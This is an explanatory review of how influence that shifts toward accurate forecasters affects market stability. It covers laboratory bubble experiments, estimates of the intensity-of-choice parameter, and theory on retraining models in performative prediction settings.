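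Influence was also more unequal in unstable markets, as we would expect if the explanation were right. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because volatile prices produce larger forecasting errors, which make influence more unequal. The correlation would appear even if unequal influence had no effect on prices.

It is harder to explain why low sensitivity would reduce mispricing in stable markets, because advisors there had almost equal influence during the periods in which Kopányi and colleagues measured the price gap. If the improvement was real, it probably began in the first ten periods, when forecasts still differed enough for accuracy to affect influence. Giving more influence to advisors who forecast near 60 early on could have lasting effects, because prices in these markets return to the fundamental value only slowly.

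Participants could also forecast the price accurately when it was far from the fundamental value of 60. In one unstable high-sensitivity market, the average gap between the price and 60 was about 9.6, but participants' typical error, leaving out extreme forecasts, was only about 1.1. An advisor who had always forecast 60 would have had a terrible record and practically no influence, even at β = 0.1. Low sensitivity gives advisors similar influence only when their forecasts are close together. At β = 0.1, an advisor whose squared error is larger than a rival's by 90 has about 0.01% of the rival's influence.

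Participants forecast in much the same way in all three treatments, so Kopányi and colleagues found no sign that anyone tried to manipulate the price. But participants had little reason to try, because they didn't know how much influence they had and influence itself earned them nothing. Even an advisor with all the influence would have gained little by moving the price, because a forecast of 70 would have produced a price of about 69.5 and earned all but 6 of the 1,300 points. Someone who also owned the asset would have had a reason to forecast a high price.

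### Would the bubbles last?

Earlier experiments usually lasted 50 periods or fewer, which may be too few to tell whether a market is permanently unstable. They did give some reason to expect bubbles to continue, since bubbles had appeared in markets with up to 100 participants and among people who had taken part in such a market before.

Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra (2026), in *Time pressure reduces financial bubbles*, ran asset markets for about 150 periods. Participants again had equal influence and forecast two periods ahead. In 12 of the markets, they had 25 seconds per period, about as long as people took in earlier experiments. Prices in all 12 fluctuated strongly during the first 50 periods, and some rose above 500, compared with a fundamental price of 126.4.

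After that, most markets became calmer. From periods 11–50 to periods 106–145, volatility fell in 11 of the 12 markets (p = 0.001) and mispricing fell in 10 (p = 0.021). If the experiment had ended after 50 periods, the bubbles would have looked permanent. Participants earned much less in volatile markets, and they gradually adopted forecasting strategies that worked better.

The calm was fragile, however. In at least four of the 12 markets, large swings returned after the price seemed to have converged.

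Anufriev and colleagues also ran 19 markets in which participants had only six seconds per period. In the first 50 periods, prices were more stable than in the slower markets, because participants tended to forecast the last price instead of extrapolating the trend. This fits the calculation above, since forecasting the last price means θ = 0. But these markets did not become more stable over time, and by the end their volatility no longer differed significantly from that of the slower markets.

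These results don't show how long the extra volatility that Kopányi and colleagues found would last. Participants in high-sensitivity markets might also learn to extrapolate less, which could eliminate the difference between the treatments. But high sensitivity could slow this learning. Someone who starts to forecast closer to the fundamental price always moves the market a little in that direction when all participants have equal influence. That person, though, may have no effect on the price under high sensitivity until a bubble bursts, and would earn less than the others until then. An experiment of about 150 periods in which influence depends on accuracy could show which effect is stronger.

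A longer track record might help too. Kopányi and colleagues expect that if the computer had scored advisors over many more periods, the advisors would have had nearly equal influence, because their forecasts were so similar that their total errors would hardly differ. They expect a shorter record to make influence erratic. They didn't test either prediction, and the first depends on the advisors' forecasts staying similar.

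They also expect little change under negative feedback, because earlier experiments found that prices converge quickly even when one person's forecast determines them. This is plausible for markets like the one with the slope of −20/21. It is less certain for markets like the goods market where a small rise in forecasts caused a large fall in the price, because forecasts there failed to settle even when participants had equal influence.

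## How strongly do people react to differences in past performance?

In the switching models, a market can settle at a low β and fluctuate at a high one. But Brock and Hommes chose the value of β themselves, and Kopányi and colleagues had a computer apply it. To learn which case is realistic, researchers have watched people switch between options whose past performance they could see, and tried to infer β from prices, fund flows and surveys.

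### A market where people do the switching

Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra (2018), in *A laboratory experiment on the heuristic switching model*, built a simplified version of the Brock–Hommes market. Participants repeatedly chose between two investments, A and B. Investment A stands for the costly forecast that stabilizes the price, and B for the cheap forecast that destabilizes it. If x is the price's distance from its fundamental value, the next distance is

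x' = λ × (share choosing B) × x

plus a small random shock, with λ = 2.1. The gap therefore grows when more than 1/2.1, or 47.6%, of the group choose B, and shrinks when fewer do. A pays x² − C more than B, where C is the cost of the stabilizing option. B is the better choice near the fundamental price, and A is better once the gap exceeds √C.

If people follow the exponential rule, the share choosing B is 1/(1 + exp(β(x² − C))), where x is the last observed distance from the fundamental price. Near the fundamental price, this share is more than half for any positive β, so the price always moves away from it. The price can then settle at a distance where 47.6% choose B, which requires x² = C + ln(1.1)/β. By the slope test, this steady state is stable as long as βC is below about 1.81, so β must be below about 0.23 when C = 8 and about 18.1 when C = 0.1.

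The table shows x over eight periods for C = 8, without shocks.

| β | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 2.06 | 2.64 | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.97 | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.04 | 3.73 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 1.61 | 3.17 | 1.76 | 3.41 |

At β = 0.12 the price ends up too high but steady. At β = 0.5 it keeps rising and crashing.

The 80 participants, mostly students in Sydney, played in groups of 10. Each person played 40 periods at each of two costs, 8 and 0.1, and changed groups in between, so there were eight groups at each cost. Participants saw the past payoffs of both options, but not x or the cost.

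In all eight high-cost groups, the price rose for several periods and then crashed, and this happened two or three times in the first half of the session. In the second half the pattern disappeared, and the price fluctuated irregularly, away from its fundamental value. The low-cost groups had only small fluctuations from the start. Four of the high-cost groups were made up of people who had just played 40 calm periods at low cost, but they produced the same early bubbles as the others.

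Anufriev and colleagues then fitted the exponential rule to people's choices, allowing for a built-in preference for one option. They estimated β at 0.12 when the cost was high (0.08 to 0.17 across individual groups) and 5.71 when it was low (2.36 to 11.35). Both estimates are below the thresholds for their markets, so under the fitted rule, the price should settle in both, though not at its fundamental value.

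Two further groups of 33 people played 60 periods at high cost and also had early bubbles that later faded. The estimates of β for these groups over the whole session were 0.15 and 0.16. Estimates from only the first 10 periods were above the stability threshold, but they fell below it when the first 20 periods were used. Small groups and short sessions are therefore unlikely to explain the result, although this evidence comes from only two groups.

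### Did people's sensitivity change, or only the size of the payoffs?

Anufriev and colleagues conclude that β is a response to the environment. In their view, people in the high-cost market noticed that past payoffs were a poor guide to future ones, paid less attention to them, and so calmed the market. The models we have looked at leave this out, because they keep β constant however wild the market becomes. The same reasoning suggests a problem for regulators. If a policy makes a market calmer, traders may start to react more strongly to small differences in profit, which would undo some of the policy's effect. (The paper's conclusion also proposes that β should rise with the volatility of payoffs. This is probably a slip, since the estimates show the reverse.)

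There is a simpler explanation for much of the gap between 0.12 and 5.71, which is that payoff differences were much larger in one market than in the other. If we measure the price gap in units of √C, so that z = x/√C, the rule becomes

z' = 2.1 × z / (1 + exp(βC(z² − 1)))

The cost now matters only through the product βC. Apart from the shocks, the low-cost market differs from the high-cost one only in that its payoff differences are 80 times smaller. If people judged each difference relative to its usual size, their β would therefore be 80 times as large at low cost. The estimated β was 48 times as large, and βC was 0.96 at high cost and 0.57 at low cost.

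The researchers considered this explanation and replied that average payoffs and average payoff differences were roughly the same in both markets. But the spread of the differences matters too. From the reported means and standard deviations of x, we estimate that payoff differences had a standard deviation of roughly 5 to 8 at high cost and 0.1 to 0.2 at low cost. In both markets, then, a lead of one standard deviation roughly doubled the odds that someone chose the option with the better last payoff, so people may have been about equally sensitive to relative differences in both.

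Scale also complicates the comparison of volatility. The standard deviation of the price gap was 1.1 to 1.5 at high cost and 0.2 to 0.3 at low cost, but √C, which sets the scale of the gap, is nine times as large at high cost. The share choosing B is not measured on that scale, and its standard deviation did not differ significantly between the two markets (p = 0.143).

The fall in β during the longer sessions is better evidence that people adapted. The standard deviation of payoff differences fell from about 5 in the first 20 periods to 3 in the last 20, so β should have risen if people had simply adjusted to the current size of the differences. They seem to have learned to rely less on past payoffs, although they may instead have compared each difference with the largest ones in the history on their screens.

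Both explanations count against models with a fixed β, in which making the stabilizing forecast more expensive brings the market closer to instability. If people judge payoffs relative to their usual size, doubling the cost might roughly halve β and leave the market about as stable as before.

### Switching when choices don't affect the payoffs

In a market with feedback, people's choices change the payoffs they react to. Anufriev, Bao and Tuinstra (2016) removed this feedback in *Microfoundations for Switching Behavior in Heterogeneous Agent Models* by generating the returns of several investment funds in advance. In each of 40 periods, 91 students in Amsterdam each chose one fund and then saw what every fund had earned. The students then repeated the task with a different set of funds.

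Three of the sets contained two funds. In one set, returns were random and past results had no predictive value. In another, returns came from the model of the goods market in which producers can buy a perfect forecast, so one fund was usually slightly worse but occasionally much better. The third set used yearly returns on the Austrian and Belgian stock indices, which changed slowly enough that the better fund usually stayed better. The estimates in the table come from the last 20 periods.

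| Returns | β | Fit | Choices of the better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.13 | 0.02 | 52% |
| From the goods-market model | 0.37 | 0.23 | 83% |
| Persistent | 4.41 | 0.50 | 72% |

McFadden's R² measures how well the rule fits people's choices. It is 0 if past returns don't improve predictions beyond a constant preference for one fund, and would be 1 if the rule predicted choices perfectly.

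Anufriev and colleagues conclude that β is higher when past returns are a better guide to future ones. They argue that the pattern isn't due to units, because average returns were about 5 points in every set. That argument has the same weakness as before, since the gap between two stock indices that rise and fall together may be much smaller than the gap between two random series with the same average. But the fit doesn't depend on units. Past returns explained almost none of the choices between random funds and a large part of the choices between persistent ones, so people adjusted how much they relied on the record.

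The adjustment was incomplete, since β was still significantly above zero when returns were random. People chased past returns a little even when they had nothing to gain from it. They also preferred fund A. The fitted rule implies that if both random funds had just earned the same, two-thirds of people would choose A, perhaps because it came first on the screen or because it did well early on by chance. An advisor could similarly keep some influence for reasons unrelated to its latest results.

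When returns came from the goods-market model, people counted a good result in the last period in a fund's favour but a good result two periods before that against it, as if they had noticed the cycle. The standard rule doesn't allow for this. A version with four past periods and separate reactions to each fund described their choices much better. Their behaviour supports the objection that people in the goods market would learn to anticipate the swings.

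Adding a third persistent fund lowered the estimate of β to 1.97. With four funds, people's choices no longer fitted any simple version of the rule, because the results of one fund affected the choice between the others. The experiment therefore gives less support to models that apply a single β to many advisors than to models with two or three.

### Estimating β from prices

Outside such experiments, researchers rarely see anyone choose a forecasting rule. Anufriev and Hommes (2012), in *Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments*, worked backwards from prices and forecasts in 20 laboratory markets. In each market, six participants forecast an asset price two periods ahead, for about 50 periods. The researchers assumed that people switch between four rules that participants in some of these markets had often used:

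- an adaptive rule, which averages the last price and the last forecast
- a weak trend rule, which adds 0.4 times the latest price change to the last price
- a strong trend rule, which adds 1.3 times the latest change
- an anchoring rule, which adds the latest change to the midpoint between the last price and the average price so far.

Each rule gains influence as its squared errors fall, but the model has two extra parameters, which set how quickly people forget old errors and how many people keep their current rule each period. By trial and error, Anufriev and Hommes arrived at a β of 0.4, with each error counting 0.7 times as much as the one after it and 90% of people keeping their rule. Because old errors add up in this model, a β of 0.4 is equivalent to a β of about 1.3 applied to the average squared errors that Kopányi and colleagues used. That is between their mild setting of 0.1 and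 their strong setting of 5, although influence shifts more slowly here because only 10% of people reconsider each period.

The table gives mean squared errors for forecasts of the next price in five of the markets. The fixed shares are 25% for each rule.

| Market | Best single rule | Four rules, fixed shares | Switching, β = 0.4 | Switching, best fit | Best-fitting β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow convergence | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 10 |
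| Lasting oscillations | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 10 |
| Shrinking oscillations | 66 | 68 | 41 | 35 | 0.13 |
| Large swings that later fade | 159 | 141 | 86 | 76 | 0.58 |
| Bubble close to 1,000 | 2,909 | 7,460 | 2,931 | 2,815 | 0.92 |

Switching improves on fixed shares in all five markets, which is good evidence that influence moved between forecasting rules. The value of β is much less certain. The best-fitting values run from 0.13 to 10, which was the highest value allowed. In several markets, moving from 0.4 to the best-fitting value reduces the error only slightly, even though the other two parameters change as well. A long memory, or a large share of people who keep their rule, can slow the shift of influence much as a low β does, so these effects are hard to tell apart using prices alone.

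The switching model also did well at predicting prices it had not been fitted to. The researchers fitted it to 40 periods at a time, predicted the next one or two prices, and compared the errors with those of a standard statistical model that extrapolates from the last two prices. The switching model was more accurate in almost all of the 20 markets. In the market with large swings that later faded, its average squared error one period ahead was 4.2, compared with 13.9 for the statistical model. But fitting β closely to one stretch of data can make the next predictions worse. In a market with growing oscillations, the version with fitted parameters had an error of 15.0, compared with 9.8 for the version with β fixed at 0.4.

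These participants saw prices and their own forecasts, but not a list of forecasting rules with each rule's past errors. They may simply have changed how they extrapolated. The results show that a switching model describes such markets well, but they don't show that people compared the records of rival advisors.

### Mutual funds and inflation surveys

Estimates from outside the laboratory depend on even more assumptions. *Estimating the Intensity of Choice in a Dynamic Mutual Fund Allocation Decision* (Goldbaum and Mizrach, 2008) examines how US investors divided new money between 161 actively managed funds and 37 index funds from 1994 to 2003. The study concentrates on new money because taxes and fees can keep investors from moving what they have already invested. All the funds tracked the S&P 500 fairly closely, so investors had little reason to prefer one kind except for its returns,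 costs and risk. The index funds returned an average of 10.49% a year and the active funds 9.70%.

Goldbaum and Mizrach estimate that investors with a relative risk aversion of 2 would move 1% of their money from active to index funds for an extra 0.34 percentage points of return. This is a weak reaction, and part of it may reflect the growing popularity of index funds, which were still fairly new and could have attracted money regardless of their recent returns.

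In *The Theory of Rationally Heterogeneous Expectations*, Branch used the University of Michigan's survey of US households, which asks people to forecast inflation over the next year. The survey doesn't record how people make their forecasts, so Branch inferred this by comparing their answers with the forecasts of three methods: repeating the latest inflation rate, averaging past rates, and using a statistical model with several economic variables. When a method's squared errors rose relative to those of the others, fewer people used it. But people also had built-in preferences between methods, and a method's errors had to pass some threshold before they gave it up.

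In all of these studies, people move towards whatever has performed better, but the estimates of β vary widely. In their review of earlier work, Anufriev and colleagues list values of 0.9, 1.9 and 6.53 from the mutual fund study, and values between 1.99 and 9.26 from a study of US inflation by Cornea-Madeira and colleagues. The three mutual fund values come from the same investors and flows of money, but Goldbaum and Mizrach calculated them for three levels of risk aversion, and the level changes the scale of risk-adjusted returns. The inflation estimates depend on which forecasting rule the researchers attribute to one group of forecasters.

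Values of β from different studies are also hard to compare because their units differ. For example, β multiplies risk-adjusted returns in the fund study but squared forecast errors in Branch's model. It would be better to compare how far influence shifts when one option leads by a typical amount, as in the calculation for the high- and low-cost markets, but published studies rarely give the performance figures needed to do this. In 2017, ter Ellen and colleagues avoided the problem by having people in their model react to relative differences in profit. Their estimates still varied between markets, so units are probably not the only reason that β varies.

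### How people respond to an AI's accuracy

In these studies, people reacted to the records of funds, investments and forecasting rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to an AI advisor's record. In the experiment, 545 Americans read transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. They guessed which contestant was truthful in each of five transcripts. They then saw an AI's guess for each one and could submit it instead of their own.

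The guesses came from GPT-4, but the researchers selected the transcripts so that the AI was right in one, two or three of the five. Only some participants learned this accuracy rate before deciding. The table shows how often participants replaced their own guess with a different guess from the AI.

| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% |
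| 40% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% |

When the AIs' accuracy was hidden, participants relied on the worst AI about as much as on the best, and the small differences in reliance were not significant. Disclosing the accuracy reduced reliance on the two weaker AIs but not on the best one. This is probably because participants expected an AI to be right about 60% of the time, so a disclosed rate of 60% matched their expectations and lower rates fell short. People who expect more from AI might also rely less on an AI with a disclosed rate of 60%.

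Telling participants how accurate the AI was prevented some harm. With the 20%-accurate AI, participants who didn't know its accuracy became about five percentage points less accurate than they had been on their own, while those who knew it did no worse. Reliance also depended on details of the procedure. When the researchers asked people to estimate the AI's accuracy before they saw its guesses, the answers were similar, but asking changed how often people switched to the weakest AI.

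The experiment doesn't yield an estimate of β. Participants saw one accuracy figure rather than a record that changed over time, and they chose between an AI and their own judgement rather than between several advisors. Each level of accuracy also came with different transcripts. The switch rates depend partly on how often the AI disagreed with participants, because nobody could switch when the guesses matched. The experiment does show that influence may not follow accuracy at all when people can't see the record, which fits the interpretation of β as a measure of how accurately people observe performance.

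The 2016 fund experiment could be adapted to measure β for AI advisors. Each period, participants would see the latest errors of several AI forecasters and choose one. Researchers could vary the size of the errors separately from how well past accuracy predicts future accuracy to find out which of the two changes β. To learn whether β is high enough to cause instability, they would also have to let the chosen forecasts affect the outcome.

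## When does a model retrained on outcomes it influenced settle down?

In the economic models and experiments, influence moved between forecasting rules that mostly stayed the same. AI forecasters themselves also change, because their developers retrain them on recent data that include outcomes earlier forecasts affected. We can isolate the effect of retraining by holding a model's influence constant.

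### A model that changes its own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) sets out the standard framework for this problem. Let θ be a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Deploying the model produces data from a distribution D(θ) that depends on those parameters, whereas ordinary machine-learning theory assumes one fixed distribution. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

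Let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss, a measure of its error on a data point z. Its performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data its own deployment produces. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two can differ, using the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast.

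The same math applies to a video platform with two equally common kinds of video. If the platform forecast 50% for both, viewers would finish 60% of the first kind and 40% of the second. The platform promotes videos with high forecasts, so each percentage point a forecast is above or below 50% moves the actual completion rate by 0.3 points in the same direction. The model forecasts 50% + t for the first kind and 50% − t for the second, and training sets t.

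| Model | Forecasts | Actual rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 64.3% and 35.7% | 64.3% and 35.7% | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 75% and 25% | 67.5% and 32.5% | 0.2250 |

The errors count a finished video as 1 and an unfinished one as 0. The stable model's forecasts come true, while the optimal model exaggerates by 7.5 points for both kinds of video. The optimal model still has the lower average error because its exaggeration pushes completion rates closer to 0% or 100%, which makes viewers' behaviour easier to predict.

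A developer can test whether a model is stable by collecting data after deployment, retraining, and checking whether the model changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that no such test exists for optimality, because the data don't show how other models would have performed if deployed. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when changing the model changes the data only slightly and the loss has suitable properties. Without such conditions, a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model.

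### The convergence theorem

Suppose a developer repeatedly deploys a model, collects the resulting data, and replaces the model with the one that fits those data best. Whether this process settles down depends on three quantities.

- Sensitivity, ε, measures how much the data move when the model changes. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the distributions they produce are at most ε × d apart. The distance between distributions is the smallest average distance by which data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.
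- Strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A high γ means that the data clearly favour one model over its neighbours.
- Smoothness, M, measures how much the slope of the loss, as a function of the parameters, can change when a data point moves by one unit. A low M means that small changes in the data have little effect on training.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model, from any starting point, if

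ε < γ/M

To see why, take two models that are a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd, so at any given parameters, the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most Mεd. Now consider the model that fits the second dataset best. The slope of the second loss is zero there, so the slope of the first loss is at most Mεd. But strong convexity means that at a distance r from the best fit to the first dataset, the slope of the first loss is at least γr. The two retrained models are therefore at most ρd apart, where

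ρ = εM/γ

If ρ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. Retraining doesn't change the stable model, so every other model moves towards it. At ρ = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to the stable model by a factor of about 1,000. At ρ = 0.99, the theorem guarantees only that the distance halves in 69 rounds.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Suppose the loss is y × θ, where θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is a positive number ε times the deployed θ. If the deployed θ is positive, so is y, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, so the next model is θ = 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 however small ε is. Because this loss is a straight line in θ, with no curvature, a tiny change in the data can move the best fit from one end of the range to the other.

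The condition guarantees convergence, but retraining can also converge without it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that repeatedly retrains a credit-scoring model, using about 18,000 real loan records. In the simulation, applicants could change three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, even at some sensitivities above the theorem's limit, but failed to converge when they responded strongly.

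### A forecast of travel time

The simplest case is a model that predicts a single number. Suppose a navigation service forecasts the average travel time on a road, θ minutes, and the forecast changes how many people drive there. The actual average is μ + aθ. With squared error, the best fit to the data is their average, so retraining gives

θ' = μ + aθ

The stable forecast is μ/(1 − a). Retraining converges to it only if |a| is below 1, by the slope test from the first section. The theorem gives the same condition, because γ and M are equal for squared error and the sensitivity is |a|.

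The table uses μ = 60 for a = −0.5 and μ = 88 for a = −1.2, so that the stable forecast is 40 minutes in both cases. In the last column, the developer retrains on data from all rounds so far instead of only the latest.

| Round | a = −0.5, latest data | a = −1.2, latest data | a = −1.2, all past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 35.0 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| 2 | 42.5 | 54.4 | 41.2 |
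| 3 | 38.8 | 22.7 | 40.3 |
| 4 | 40.6 | 60.7 | 40.1 |
| 5 | 39.7 | 15.1 | 40.1 |

At a = −1.2, drivers overreact, and retraining on the latest data makes each error 20% larger than the last. The formula eventually gives negative travel times. On a real road, drivers' reactions would have to weaken before that happened, so the swings would stop growing, but they might not disappear.

A forecast of 40 minutes would still be correct, and the developer can calculate it without waiting for retraining to converge. Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough if the reaction is linear and doesn't change. The forecast first fell by 22 minutes and then rose by 26.4, so a = 26.4/(−22) = −1.2. Then μ = 28 + 1.2 × 50 = 88, and the stable forecast is 88/2.2 = 40. If road conditions change between rounds, this calculation can't separate their effect from the forecast's.

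Using all past data works here because old data dampen the overreaction. With positive feedback, old data also slow useful corrections. Suppose a = 0.9, so that each round of training on only the latest data removes 10% of the error. With all past data, the error is eventually proportional to the number of rounds raised to the power −0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. Hardt finds the same pattern for language models trained on text that earlier versions wrote. If 10% of each new training set is real text and the rest comes from the latest model, the model's distance from the real distribution falls by 10% a round. If developers also keep all earlier text, convergence is far slower. Both results assume unlimited data and perfect training.

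Developers can also add a penalty for large predictions, a standard technique called regularization. With a penalty of δθ², retraining gives

θ' = (μ + aθ)/(1 + δ)

which converges if |a| is below 1 + δ. The cost is bias. With a = −1.2 and δ = 0.5, the forecast settles at 32.6 minutes while the actual average is 48.9. Hardt's point is that the bias may not matter for rankings. If a platform forecasts many items at once, and the same a and δ apply to all of them, the penalty shrinks every forecast by the same factor. The items then end up in the order of their underlying quality, even if the platform's own influence on the outcomes is much stronger. A travel-time service needs the actual number, so it would have to correct for the penalty.

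### Decisions with a cutoff

Sensitivity is finite only if small changes in the model cause small changes in the data. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) note that this condition fails when people act on a prediction only once it passes a cutoff, as often happens in medicine and education.

Suppose a school gives extra help to a group of similar pupils if their predicted risk of dropping out is at least 50%. All of them drop out without help, and none do with it. If the model predicts 0, nobody gets help and everyone drops out, so the retrained model predicts 1. Everyone then gets help and nobody drops out, so the next model predicts 0. The predictions alternate between 0 and 1 indefinitely, and each one is completely wrong. No stable model exists, for the same reason that no single number was correct for the all-or-nothing bridge.

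Less effective help can also cause alternation if it moves the risk across the cutoff. If help reduces the dropout rate from 70% to 40%, the predictions alternate between 70% and 40%. If it reduces the rate only to 60%, a prediction of 60% is stable, because the pupils keep getting help.

Decisions can also determine which outcomes a developer sees. A bank, for example, must lend to applicants to learn whether they repay. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining a model only on the observed outcomes can undermine the guarantee that it will converge. They propose training the model against the worst case within a plausible range for the missing outcomes, which keeps it within a bounded distance of the true stable model.

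### Stability on average

Farina and Perdomo found a form of stability that needs no assumption about how predictions affect the data. It applies to a mixture of models, from which a developer picks one at random for each prediction. A mixture is performatively stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced.

Farina and Perdomo's result uses regret, as defined earlier, with the best fixed model as the alternative. A no-regret algorithm keeps its average regret per round close to zero in the long run, even if its latest choice affects the data. Suppose such an algorithm produces T models, one after another, and the developer then picks one at random with equal probability. They prove that, on average over the random data, this mixture falls short of stability by at most the total regret divided by T. The proof is short because low regret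 means that no fixed model would have done much better on the data the deployed models produced, so it remains only to show that random variation in the data averages out.

For the school, retraining on all past data is a no-regret algorithm. If the first model predicts a low risk, the later predictions are 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 43%, approaching 50%. The squared error falls from 1, when the predictions alternated between 0% and 100%, to about 0.25, and no other prediction could do better in this example.

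But the pupils' outcomes don't settle. Pupils with a predicted dropout risk of exactly 50% get help and those just below 50% don't, so whole groups still alternate between graduating and dropping out. A model that always predicted a 100% risk would get every pupil through school, but its accuracy would be the worst possible. Stability and optimality here concern prediction error, not whether the outcomes are good.

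Farina and Perdomo conclude that common learning algorithms naturally stabilize feedback loops. This is true of algorithms with low regret, such as retraining on all past data or adjusting the model in suitably small steps. Retraining from scratch on only the latest data, which produced the alternating predictions, has high regret. Its average squared error was 1, while a constant prediction of 50% would have had an error of 0.25 on the same data, so its average regret stays at 0.75.

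The guarantee also concerns the whole mixture and may not hold for the last model in the sequence. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo show when a single model is enough. If ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of a mixture that meets a slightly stricter definition of stability gives one stable model. (The paper's main result is a method that needs far fewer deployments.)

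These guarantees don't directly cover large neural networks. The 2020 theorem requires a strongly convex loss, and the no-regret algorithms that Farina and Perdomo use require at least a convex one. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, so it may have many separate low points.

### Why a single stable model can be hard to find

If ρ is above 1, retraining may fail to find a stable model, and no other efficient method is likely to work in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once ρ is slightly above 1. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but it may be very hard to find. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player in a game gains by deviating alone.

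Even with squared error and data that respond linearly to the model, the problem is hard when many parameters affect one another and each is limited to a range. The travel time example didn't have this difficulty, so we could solve it with simple arithmetic. To reduce the harder problem to ordinary linear equations, a developer would need to know which parameters end up at their lower limit, which at their upper limit and which in between. With 50 parameters, there are 3⁵⁰ combinations, or about 7 × 10²³.

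Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit that doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about computation. If a developer can learn about people's reactions only by deploying a model and finding the best fit to the resulting data, the number of trials needed can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. These are worst-case results, so a particular forecasting problem may be much easier. They also concern single models, so they don't conflict with the efficient methods for finding stable mixtures.

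### When the world also changes on its own

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as the seasons or new policies. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models both kinds of change. In each round t, a share αₜ of the data comes from an outside distribution that the model can't affect, and the rest comes from D(θ).

Training data that the model did not influence weaken the feedback. If such data always make up a share α of the training set, the convergence condition becomes (1 − α)ρ < 1. In the travel-time example with a = −1.2, retraining on the latest data would converge if the forecast did not affect more than one-sixth of the trips in the data. But if conditions for those trips keep changing, the stable forecast changes too, and the retrained model lags behind it. Lee and Zrnic prove that the retrained model's total excess loss, relative to each round's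 stable model, is at most a constant plus a multiple of the total distance the stable model moves.

In simulations based on credit records from 30,000 people, a larger share of data the model didn't influence reduced the excess loss when that data stayed the same, but increased it when that data changed at random every round. A large unaffected population therefore makes retraining more stable only if that population is fairly predictable.

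### Influence that doesn't depend on accuracy

In the 2020 framework, deploying the same model again always produces the same distribution of data, however accurate its earlier predictions were. Retraining changes the model's parameters, but the model can't gain followers through a good track record or lose them to a rival. This is a large omission for AI advisors that people can choose between.

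In the travel-time example, suppose the actual average is 88 − 1.2wθ minutes, where θ is the forecast and w is the share of drivers who follow it. If half of them do, then a = −0.6, and retraining on the latest data converges to a correct forecast of 55 minutes. If this accuracy attracts all the other drivers, a becomes −1.2 and the forecast that would prove correct drops to 40 minutes. Retraining from 55 now gives 22, 61.6 and 14.1 minutes, with growing errors, so the service's earlier accuracy has made its forecasts unstable. Drivers might then abandon the service, which would weaken the feedback and let the forecasts settle again.

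Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on the entire history of deployed models, so it can cover influence that changes over time. A no-regret algorithm still does about as well, on average, as any fixed model would have done on the same data. But those data already reflect how many drivers followed the service in each round, so the guarantee doesn't show whether influence or travel times ever settle.

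## What changes when several predictors influence the same outcome?

When several navigation services forecast travel times on the same road, each learns from traffic that its rivals also affected. Researchers have proved when such groups of learning predictors stabilize or become chaotic, but mostly with each predictor's influence held constant. In other studies, more accurate predictors gain influence, but the models leave out either learning or feedback.

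### Learning predictors with constant influence

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied n predictors of one outcome, such as hedge funds that forecast the same price and trade on their forecasts. Each predictor sees a list of features x, such as economic indicators, and forecasts θᵢ·x, a weighted average of them. The outcome is

y = θ₀·x − Σᵢ λᵢ(θᵢ·x) + noise

where θ₀·x is what the features alone would produce, and λᵢ is predictor i's influence. These influences are positive but need not sum to one, and their total is L. Because of the minus sign, higher forecasts lower the outcome. This suits congestion better than share prices, which rise when funds buy on high forecasts.

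After each round, every predictor adjusts its weights by a method called exponentiated gradient:

new θᵢₖ ∝ θᵢₖ × exp(−ηᵢ × gᵢₖ)

Here gᵢₖ is the rate at which predictor i's expected squared error rises with its weight on feature k, with the data held fixed. The learning rate ηᵢ sets the size of the adjustment, and the predictor then rescales its weights to sum to one. Predictors ignore their own effect on the data, as in ordinary retraining.

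Piliouras and Yu proved that if the influences are fixed and all learning rates are small enough, the models converge to the only performatively stable combination. This holds for any number of features and for different starting models, under some technical conditions. Their proof works by showing that small adjustments nearly follow a smooth path along which a single function of all the models keeps falling.

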